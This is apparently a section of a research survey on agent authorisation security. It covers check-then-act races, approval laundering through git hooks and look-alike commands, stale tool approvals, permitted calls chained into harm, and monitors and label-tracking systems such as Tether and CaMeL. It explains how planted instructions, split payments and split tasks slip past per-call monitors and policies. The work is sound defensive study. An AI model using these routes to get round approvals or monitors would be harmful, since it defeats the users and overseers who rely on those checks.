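A check can be correct and the action still wrong if something changes between the two. A hash of the call, as in SUDP, stops anyone from changing the recipient or the amount after approval. It doesn't cover the state of the account, the programs a command starts, the files those programs read or the tool's code.

| What changes after the check | Example | What the remedy has to bind |
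|---|---|---|
| The call | The recipient is different | A hash of the whole call |
| The state that the agent read | A price rises before the agent buys | The condition, tested in the same step as the action |
| The programs that a command starts | A script adds a file to an approved commit | The effects of the command |
| The files that an approved file refers to | A deployment grants new permissions | A hash of every file the run reads |
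| The tool | A tool server's definition changes after approval | The definition and the version of the code |

### A race between two steps

Operating system researchers call this kind of delay a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a Unix program that runs with full administrator rights but should write only to files that its user may change. The program checks whether the user may write to /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X. If someone makes that name refer to the system's password file between the two steps, the program opens the password file, which it never checked.

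An attacker can exploit the gap only if the program leaves an interval between the check and the use, and someone untrusted can use that interval to change what the check relied on. Even with that interval, the program is safe from this attack in a directory that only trusted users can change.

Bishop and Dilger also explain which pairs of steps are safe. Unix looks up a file's name every time a program uses it, but a file descriptor, the reference a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to the same file. A program that opens the file once and uses the descriptor for both the check and the write therefore can't write to a different file from the one it checked.

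Agents make the interval between reading a state and acting on it much longer, because the model reasons in between. Suppose an agent sees that the electricity bill is unpaid, and the user pays it by phone while the model is still working. As *CoAgent* describes, a value that an agent has read stays in its context until something makes the agent read it again. The agent still treats the bill as unpaid and pays it again. A single-use grant would not prevent the second payment, because the agent has not used its grant yet.

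### TOCTOU-Bench

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for such gaps in AgentDojo's user tasks. Of the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls, 56 had a correct sequence in which a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime. The figure of 56 counts opportunities for an attack rather than successful attacks. The 66 labelled tasks form the TOCTOU-Bench benchmark.

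The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector of risky tool pairs found only 25% of the exposed tasks when given the benchmark's correct call sequences, and 14% when given the agent's own plans. The detector used only the tools' descriptions, whereas the researchers had also considered what the user asked for.

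The third defence combines two calls into one tool, so the model does not reason between them. With all three defences, the average interval fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with an exposed sequence fell from 12% to 8%. The drop in exposed runs is hard to interpret because it is unclear why so few runs were exposed when 55 of the 66 plans were.

The shorter interval is a clearer improvement, but another program can still change the state within 0.08 seconds. Fusing also suits only pairs of calls that need no decision from the model in between.

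### Pages that change before the click

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of agents that use a web browser. In one of its tests, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent checks, but the price rises to $700 while the model is reasoning, and the agent still buys the ticket.

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. All ten failed whenever a value changed or something such as a one-time password expired. Three coped with layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click on screen coordinates, where an advertisement may have replaced the button.

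The researchers' defence records changes to the page while the model reasons, then checks the record just before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers added the defence to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the defence and in none with it. Telling the agent in its prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

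About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final check and the click, compared with a typical planning time of around ten seconds. Jiang and colleagues could not remove this interval because browsers offer no way to check a page and act on it in a single step. The defence can also interrupt the agent over a harmless change, such as a new advertisement. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) points out that page monitoring can't detect changes made by the operating system, which matter to an agent that controls a whole desktop.

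### Testing the condition during the write

A database can close the gap completely, because it can test a condition and make a change in one atomic step. The developer still has to choose the condition. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing to release a data snapshot after reading version 17, which passed validation. An audit note then raises the version to 18, but the release is still safe. A failed validation would also raise the version to 18, but then the agent must not release the data.

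The researchers tested 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database and made a change exactly when it could do the most harm. A separate check shortly before the write gave no protection. It allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same as no check at all. Three conditions inside the write itself prevented every unsafe write in this test, but they differed in how much legitimate work they blocked:

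| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Operations safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record has the same version | 80% | 38.1% |
| The safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

Testing the safety conditions directly worked best, but it protects only against dangers that the developer has written down. When the researchers added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, all five got through. Comparing versions is cruder, but it does not require the developer to list the dangers first.

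The version number has to come from the harness. The researchers also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small models, each including the version number the model gave for the record it had read. Relying on the model's number allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while relying on the number the harness had recorded allowed none. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If the database record then advanced to that number, the database accepted the write.

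### An approved command that starts other programs

Even when nothing changes after approval, a command may do more than its text suggests. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this with Claude Code. The user had approved one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves selected changes to a project's history. The repository contained a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, which selected every changed file. The commit therefore included an edit to a notes file that the user had not meant to commit.

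The hook added the edit in 9 of 20 runs (45%), which were the only runs where a commit went through. In ten others, the agent tried to commit only one file, and Claude Code refused because the commit did not match the approved text. In the last run, the agent did not try to commit. The 45% therefore mostly reflects how often the agent used the approved wording.

In another test, the approved command `cat`, which normally displays a file, ran a different program with the same name. That program changed a configuration file in all 20 runs. In one run, the model decided it would be wrong to use its read permission to write, but the program had already made the change.

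### Why a token stopped reuse but not the hook

Wang then built a token that ties an approval to seven fields:

token = Hₖ(user, agent, session, tool, hash of arguments, scope, expiry)

Hₖ is a hash function that uses a secret key k, so only a program with the key can create a valid token. Most of these fields also appear in the single-use grants described earlier. The agent and session fields matter here because Claude Code lets a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts, use the main agent's approvals. Wang replayed recorded runs to find out which calls the token would have blocked:

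| Test | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| An agent uses an approval from another session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A hook adds an unapproved edit to a commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved test command reads a file its text does not mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

When a subagent makes the call, its identity differs from the one in the token, so the check fails. A call from another session fails for the same reason. With the hook, the user, agent, session, tool and command all match what the user approved. The command starts a program that adds the extra edit to the commit after the check, so no field reveals it. The token stopped one of the nine commits, but only because the agent had added another command to the approved text.

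The token also blocked the call in all six live runs that tested reuse by a subagent or another session. The evidence on sessions is weaker than it appears in the table, because Wang made up an identifier for the earlier session instead of recording a real approval and reusing it later. The prototype also kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so an agent that found the file could in principle make its own tokens.

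### Recording effects instead of commands

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) shows that no rule can solve this problem if it relies only on a record of the command. Suppose two projects both use `npm run build`, but one build script works entirely on the user's computer and the other also downloads something. If a policy should allow the first and refuse the second, the rule can't reliably do so, because the recorded command is the same for both.

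The researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened afterwards, looking at six kinds of effect, such as changing a file or using the network. Forty records left out at least one effect. The number fell to 17 when they added what each type of command normally does, and to 13 when they also added configuration details available before the command ran. In one case, a small configuration file showed that an approved documentation tool would contact a remote server.

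They then predicted the effects of 17 workflows before running them. On average, the predictions included 92.6% of the effects that occurred, and adding the predictions to the records reduced the missing effects from 10 to 3.

The drawback was that the policy triggered another approval prompt in 17 of 18 cases, including nine where the command had no effects beyond those already implied by its type. A stricter rule triggered only seven prompts but missed two of the seven cases where the record omitted an effect. Since people become less attentive as prompts accumulate, the extra prompts could undo some of the benefit of a more complete record.

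### Files behind an approved file

Many approvals cover a file that refers to other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes a deployment workflow, a file of instructions for putting software into service. The workflow runs Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from descriptions in other files. If someone edits one of those files after approval, the deployment may grant new permissions. The workflow's hash still matches the approved one because the workflow itself has not changed.

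Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of the 542 commits that changed a file the approved run would read, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. All of them were ordinary development, not attacks. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

In a local copy of one repository, Hossen changed a single line in a settings file and reduced the number of people who had to approve a high-risk change from one to zero. The approved policy file had not changed, so a check on that file alone accepted the edit.

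The remedy is to bind the authority set A(R, t), which contains every file in repository R that task t is set up to read. If S is the set of files covered by the approval's hash, then:

- The approval is sound if A(R, t) ⊆ S, so a change to any file that matters invalidates it.
- The approval is exact if S = A(R, t), so changes to other files do not invalidate it.

Hossen says a sound approval has "authority-set integrity". If a tool loads every file in a directory, the approval also has to cover the list of files there, or someone could add a new one. The program that runs the task must use the same files that the checker verified. If it reads them again later, what runs can again differ from what was checked.

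Approving one commit and running exactly that version is simpler and covers every file in the repository. But any later commit needs a new approval, even if it only corrects the documentation. A standing approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewal for about one commit in ten.

Deciding which files belong in the set is harder. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to create approval records for four tasks. They calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file that Hossen had identified in the workspace. Two of Claude Code's records for a Terraform deployment left out all 42 of the deployment's Terraform files. Nothing in the records showed that files were missing.

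Across 16 runs of that task, the agents chose five different sets of files. Hossen therefore recommends treating the agent's list only as a proposal. The checker should calculate the hash itself and get the list of files from a more reliable source, such as the deployment tool's record of the files it uses or a list that the project maintains and reviews.

### Tools that change after approval

Tools can also change after a user approves them. According to a 2025 security advisory cited by Hossen, Cursor asked users to approve a tool server's configuration once and then accepted later changes without asking again. Cursor has since fixed this. The approval should cover a hash of the tool's whole definition, so that any change requires a new approval.

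Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers and argues that changed tool definitions and time-of-check gaps are the same problem, although researchers usually study them separately. In both cases, a program relies on an earlier check even though what was checked may have changed since. Rashidi also describes a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project's code run before the user accepted the prompt to trust the project.

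A hash of the definition covers only the description the server sends. The server can change its code without changing the description, or the description may have been incomplete from the start. Pinning a version of the code prevents later changes but preserves any undisclosed behaviour the code already had.

### Sandboxing a tool by its effects

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking what a tool's code can do. In its example, the description of a tool called write_file mentions only writing a file, but the tool also sends usage statistics over the network. Even that could be a leak for someone working on secret code.

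Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and produces a synopsis, a short list of the tool's possible effects. For write_file, the synopsis includes writing to the file system and sending data over the network. The agent's software compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call. If the policy forbids network access, the software refuses the call, regardless of the tool's description.

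Code analysis can't determine which file a future call will write to, so if the user allows changes only inside the project folder, analysis alone would have to reject the tool. The tool's developer therefore puts a small sandbox around each operation that has an effect. The agent's software sends the sandbox the limits for the current call, and the sandbox checks the actual path against them just before the write.

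The developer might forget a sandbox or ignore the limits, so a second analysis checks that every effect passes through a sandbox and that the code can't alter the limits. A full system would also need remote attestation, which uses special hardware to confirm that the server is running the analysed code.

The researchers tested a prototype on three programming scenarios, each with a legitimate version and a harmful one:

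| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The test was very small, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each case. The prototype also works only with tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. Its network limits apply to whole domains, so they can't let an agent read posts on a website but stop it from publishing one.

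Unlike Wang's token, these sandboxes can act on what happens after a command starts. The prototype keeps a shell command's file changes temporary and checks them when the command ends, including changes made by any program the command started. It could therefore catch the false cat program changing a configuration file outside the permitted folder.

The commit hook is harder to catch because the approved and unapproved edits both go to the same repository. A rule about where the command may write would probably allow both. The policy would have to hide the notes file from the command, much as the prototype can hide a file containing a secret key while the agent publishes the rest of a project.

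## Harm from sequences of permitted calls

Several calls together can do harm even when each one is permitted and runs exactly as checked. Suppose a user lets an agent read a folder that contains a tax return and send email to outside addresses. A planted message tells the agent to summarise the tax return and email the summary to a stranger. The monitor allows the agent to read the tax return because it is in the folder. The agent writes the summary without calling a tool, so the monitor has nothing to check. The monitor then allows the email because the policy permits outside addresses. A filter that searches the email for text copied from the tax return may find nothing, since the summary uses different words.

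Payment limits can fail in a similar way. If payments of up to $500 need no approval, an agent can send someone $2,000 in four parts.

| Harm | What the monitor sees in each call | Record that would reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a private summary | A permitted file, then a permitted address | The agent has already read the tax return |
| The agent pays $2,000 in four parts | A payment within the limit | The total paid so far |

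A running total of payments has to cover the whole account, because separate totals for each payee or session miss a sum split among several payees or sessions. The EU's €100 cap on consecutive small payments without authentication applies to a running total of this kind.

Single-use grants do not prevent harm from a sequence of calls if the issuer considers each grant separately. Four grants of $500 limit each payment, but not the total. A call budget does not limit the total either if every payment has its own approval and therefore its own budget.

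*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tracking the total information an agent discloses can prevent this kind of harm. An agent based on Qwen3-30B shared calendar information for a user who had consented to a limited total disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every call was permitted. A guard that compared each call with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

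Attackers can also build such sequences deliberately. *STAC* (2025) generates attacks in which every call except the last is harmless by itself. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes attacks that split a task the agent would refuse into calls it accepts. Almost three in ten of AgentLAB's long attacks succeeded against ToolFence, even though it keeps a record of the task's progress.

### What a monitor can enforce

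Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program run and can stop it. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next or what it would have done with different data. An enforceable rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run without comparing it with others.
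- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops any attempt to send. This rule would have prevented the summary of the tax return from being sent.

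For the payment limit, the monitor can store the total paid so far, S. With a limit of L, it allows a payment of a dollars only if:

S + a ≤ L

The check then adds the payment amount a to the running total S. If the limit L is $1,000, the first two $500 payments go through and the third does not. Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access rules as an example of safety properties.

A rule that a seller must deliver after a customer pays is not a safety property, because a seller who has not delivered yet may still do so. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else first, but it cannot make the seller deliver. There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because it cannot stop time from passing.

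The ban on sending also has to cover every way to send, including web requests made by scripts.

### Deciding what to remember

Banning all email after the agent reads a file would also block harmless messages, such as one about lunch. A more useful monitor has to track more than whether the agent has read a file.

Parkinson and colleagues' proposal to ban combinations of untrusted input, private data and an outside channel depends on a record of what each session has held. A session stays marked as having held private data after the permission to read the data expires, because the data may still be in the agent's context. The agent cannot clear the record by requesting a new session, and its subagents inherit the record. But the record does not track data after the agent passes it to an unrelated user or program.

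Dongol also defines a monitor that can withdraw chosen tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted data. The monitor in *Trident* (2026) stores selected values from earlier calls and results, along with the tool and field each value came from, so it could compare a payment with the price a seller quoted several steps earlier.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluated multi-step rules on data from AgentDojo and STAC. The rules' usefulness depended as much on what the record of calls contained as on what the rule language could express. Rules written with more context better separated harmful runs from harmless ones, but they relied on content that an attacker could write.

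### Two acceptable runs can reveal a secret

Schneider's first condition excludes rules about what a reader could infer. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a user lets an agent share when they are free, but not why they are busy. The agent offers slot 10 in a run where the user has an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where a confidential interview replaces that meeting. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But if the interview caused the change, someone who knows how the agent usually behaves could learn about the interview from the offer.

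Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the name hyperproperties for rules about sets of runs. Pandey and colleagues write the calendar rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other non-secret inputs, and hi is the private calendar. D picks out what the user agreed to share, which is whether each slot is free. The agent's message is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter, such as the slots offered. If two runs have the same task and the same free slots, the agent must offer the same slots in both.

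Any single run meets this condition because it matches itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never blocks an acceptable run therefore misses every violation, and using a more capable model in the monitor would not help.

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the calendar agent's actions one at a time. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless comparison. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the difference in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

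These tests do not show how often agents leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak any this way in 80 trials. An early analysis wrongly suggested a leak because the researchers' program had counted a difference in wording, even though the offered slots were identical.

A developer can look for leaks by running an agent on calendars that differ only in the private reasons. Because a language model's answers vary randomly, this takes many runs and never gives certainty. Creating the offer from the free slots alone is safer because the reasons cannot affect it, but the agent then can't use the reasons to make a better offer.

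### Labels that follow the data

A common approximation is to label private data and stop anything with that label from leaving. This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. The rule sometimes blocks labelled text that contains nothing private. It can also miss a leak, because a secret may influence a choice without any labelled data reaching the outgoing message.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run commands. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command. The monitor blocks the second upload because the report's label has changed from Public to Sensitive.

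In simplified form, Tether updates the labels like this:

| Action | Change to the labels |
|---|---|
| Copy file a to file b | b gets the label of a |
| Read file a | The agent's context gets the stricter of its own label and that of a |
| Write to file b | b gets the stricter of its own label and that of the context |

If the agent reads the tax return, its context becomes Sensitive, and so does any summary it writes to a file. If it only copies the tax return, the copy becomes Sensitive but the context's label does not change, because the model has not read the contents, so the agent can still send unrelated public data.

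Like Caper, Tether tries out each command before keeping its changes. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back network requests until the monitor has decided. The record does not show exactly which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks. It blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks through systems that Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases and background services, although Tether can block all contact with them. The scope also excludes harmful actions that break no rule about data or access. The same policy covered all the tasks, but each task needed its own initial labels for sensitive files.

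### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines labels with a plan that untrusted text cannot rewrite. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and propose an extension. For the electricity bill, the first step is to give the user's request to a privileged model, which writes a short program:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
account = extract("the payee's account number", bill)
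send_money(account, 100)
```

The privileged model writes this plan before anyone opens the bill. An interpreter, an ordinary program separate from the models, then runs the plan line by line. At the second line, it passes the bill to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the value requested. An instruction planted in the bill can make this model return a thief's account number, but it can't add another payment to the plan.

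The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. The account number's source is the bill, which is untrusted. As in PACT, a value computed from other values inherits their sources.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the payment whether the account belongs to the electricity company or a thief. In the earlier example, only the user would be permitted to read the tax return and its summary, so the policy could block an email sending the summary to a stranger.

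### CaMeL's protection and its cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which has a similar design. The table covers only runs that finished.

| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
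| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but only five had succeeded without them. With the checks, the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks. Writing the plan in advance is enough to stop many of these attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task would not normally lead to a plan with the calls that the attacker needs. The benchmark therefore tests the separate plan more than it tests the labels.

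Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all four AgentDojo settings, without attacks. It completed 6 of 16 banking tasks (37.5%, the same rate that Garby and colleagues found with other models), 6 of 21 Slack tasks, 9 of 20 travel tasks and 28 of 40 workspace tasks. Strict policies caused only some of the failures. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the plan passed the checks with and without the extension but did not do what the user had asked. Ten of those were travel tasks, so relaxing the policies would have helped little there. A model that writes better plans might complete more of them.

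CaMeL is also slow. In the ToolFence comparison, it took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent.

Randori avoids much of the loss in completed tasks through endorsement, which lets a plan approve the use of a particular untrusted value in advance. For the electricity bill, the plan could endorse the account number before the agent reads the file. In both attacks that succeeded against Randori, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsement therefore has the same weakness as ToolFence's derived binding, which accepts a false account number if it comes from the expected file.

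### Leaks that labels miss

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one, CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. If a private bank balance determines whether an assignment happens, skipping the assignment can also reveal something about the balance. But the variable keeps its public label, so CaMeL may let the agent send it out.

The second gap is that the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. When a policy blocks a plan, the loop lets the privileged model try again. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret piece by piece. Garby and colleagues built Randori's retry loop inside the tracked program and checked their proofs by machine. Their guarantee still depends on the initial labels being correct, and endorsements weaken it.

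*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and inherits both gaps. It also permits branch steering, in which untrusted data influence which part of the plan runs. Suppose the plan books one hotel if the reviews are good and another if they are bad. An attacker who writes false reviews can't add a payment, but can influence which hotel the agent books.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

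CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. They can trace the recipient of a payment, but they are not designed for rules about the order of calls. Pandey and colleagues judged from CaMeL's published design that it could detect five of their eight kinds of authorization failure, but not total disclosure that exceeds a limit. CaMeL would probably also miss the four $500 payments unless a developer added a running total.

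Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a model of all the paths that the program could take and tests rules about the order of calls on every path. For example, a company might require that an agent always resolves or escalates any security ticket it opens:

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(resolved(ticket) ∨ escalated(ticket)))

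A monitor in Schneider's sense can't enforce a rule that an open ticket must eventually be resolved, because the ticket may still be resolved later. CaMeLoT can analyze the program before it runs, a case that Schneider explicitly leaves outside the result. It can therefore reject a plan that has a path with no step to resolve the ticket, and show that path to the privileged model so that the model can repair the plan. But CaMeLoT can't guarantee that the step will succeed when the agent reaches it.

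In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test shows what CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL, but it is not a fair comparison because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. CaMeLoT also needs CaMeL's runtime checks. It could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies, because some depend on facts that are unknown in advance, such as who can read a shared file.

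### Permissions spread across several agents

A harmful sequence may also involve more than one agent. One agent could read the tax return and save a summary in a shared folder, and another could email everything in that folder to an outside address. If each agent has its own monitor and the summary file does not keep the label, neither monitor covers the whole sequence.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes looking for such combinations before the agents run. The method draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if U could influence V through a point of contact, such as a message channel or a file that U can write and V can read. The influence must also reach a threshold θ, which the organisation chooses.

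The method measures influence by how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation. For two actions a and b on different resources, the distance is:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. When agents U and V share a file, U's influence on V is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read.

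The method then flags three kinds of combination:

- U can influence V and also authorise V's access to something.
- U can influence V, and V authorises U's access to something.
- U can influence V, and together they can reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

In Parisel's example of the second kind, one agent requests access to a software release and writes evidence for the request, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent can write a sensitive finance report, and the deciding agent can read a sensitive engineering policy. Finance and engineering belong to the same division, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the influence is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. Both agents stay within their individual limits of 0.5, but the method flags them as a pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own access.

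Parisel has not tested the method on real systems. The method is based on what agents could do, not the order in which they act, so it may flag combinations that never cause harm. The result also depends heavily on the threshold θ, which Parisel set to exactly 0.21875 in this example. At 0.22, the method would not flag the pair, although the requester could influence the decision just as much.
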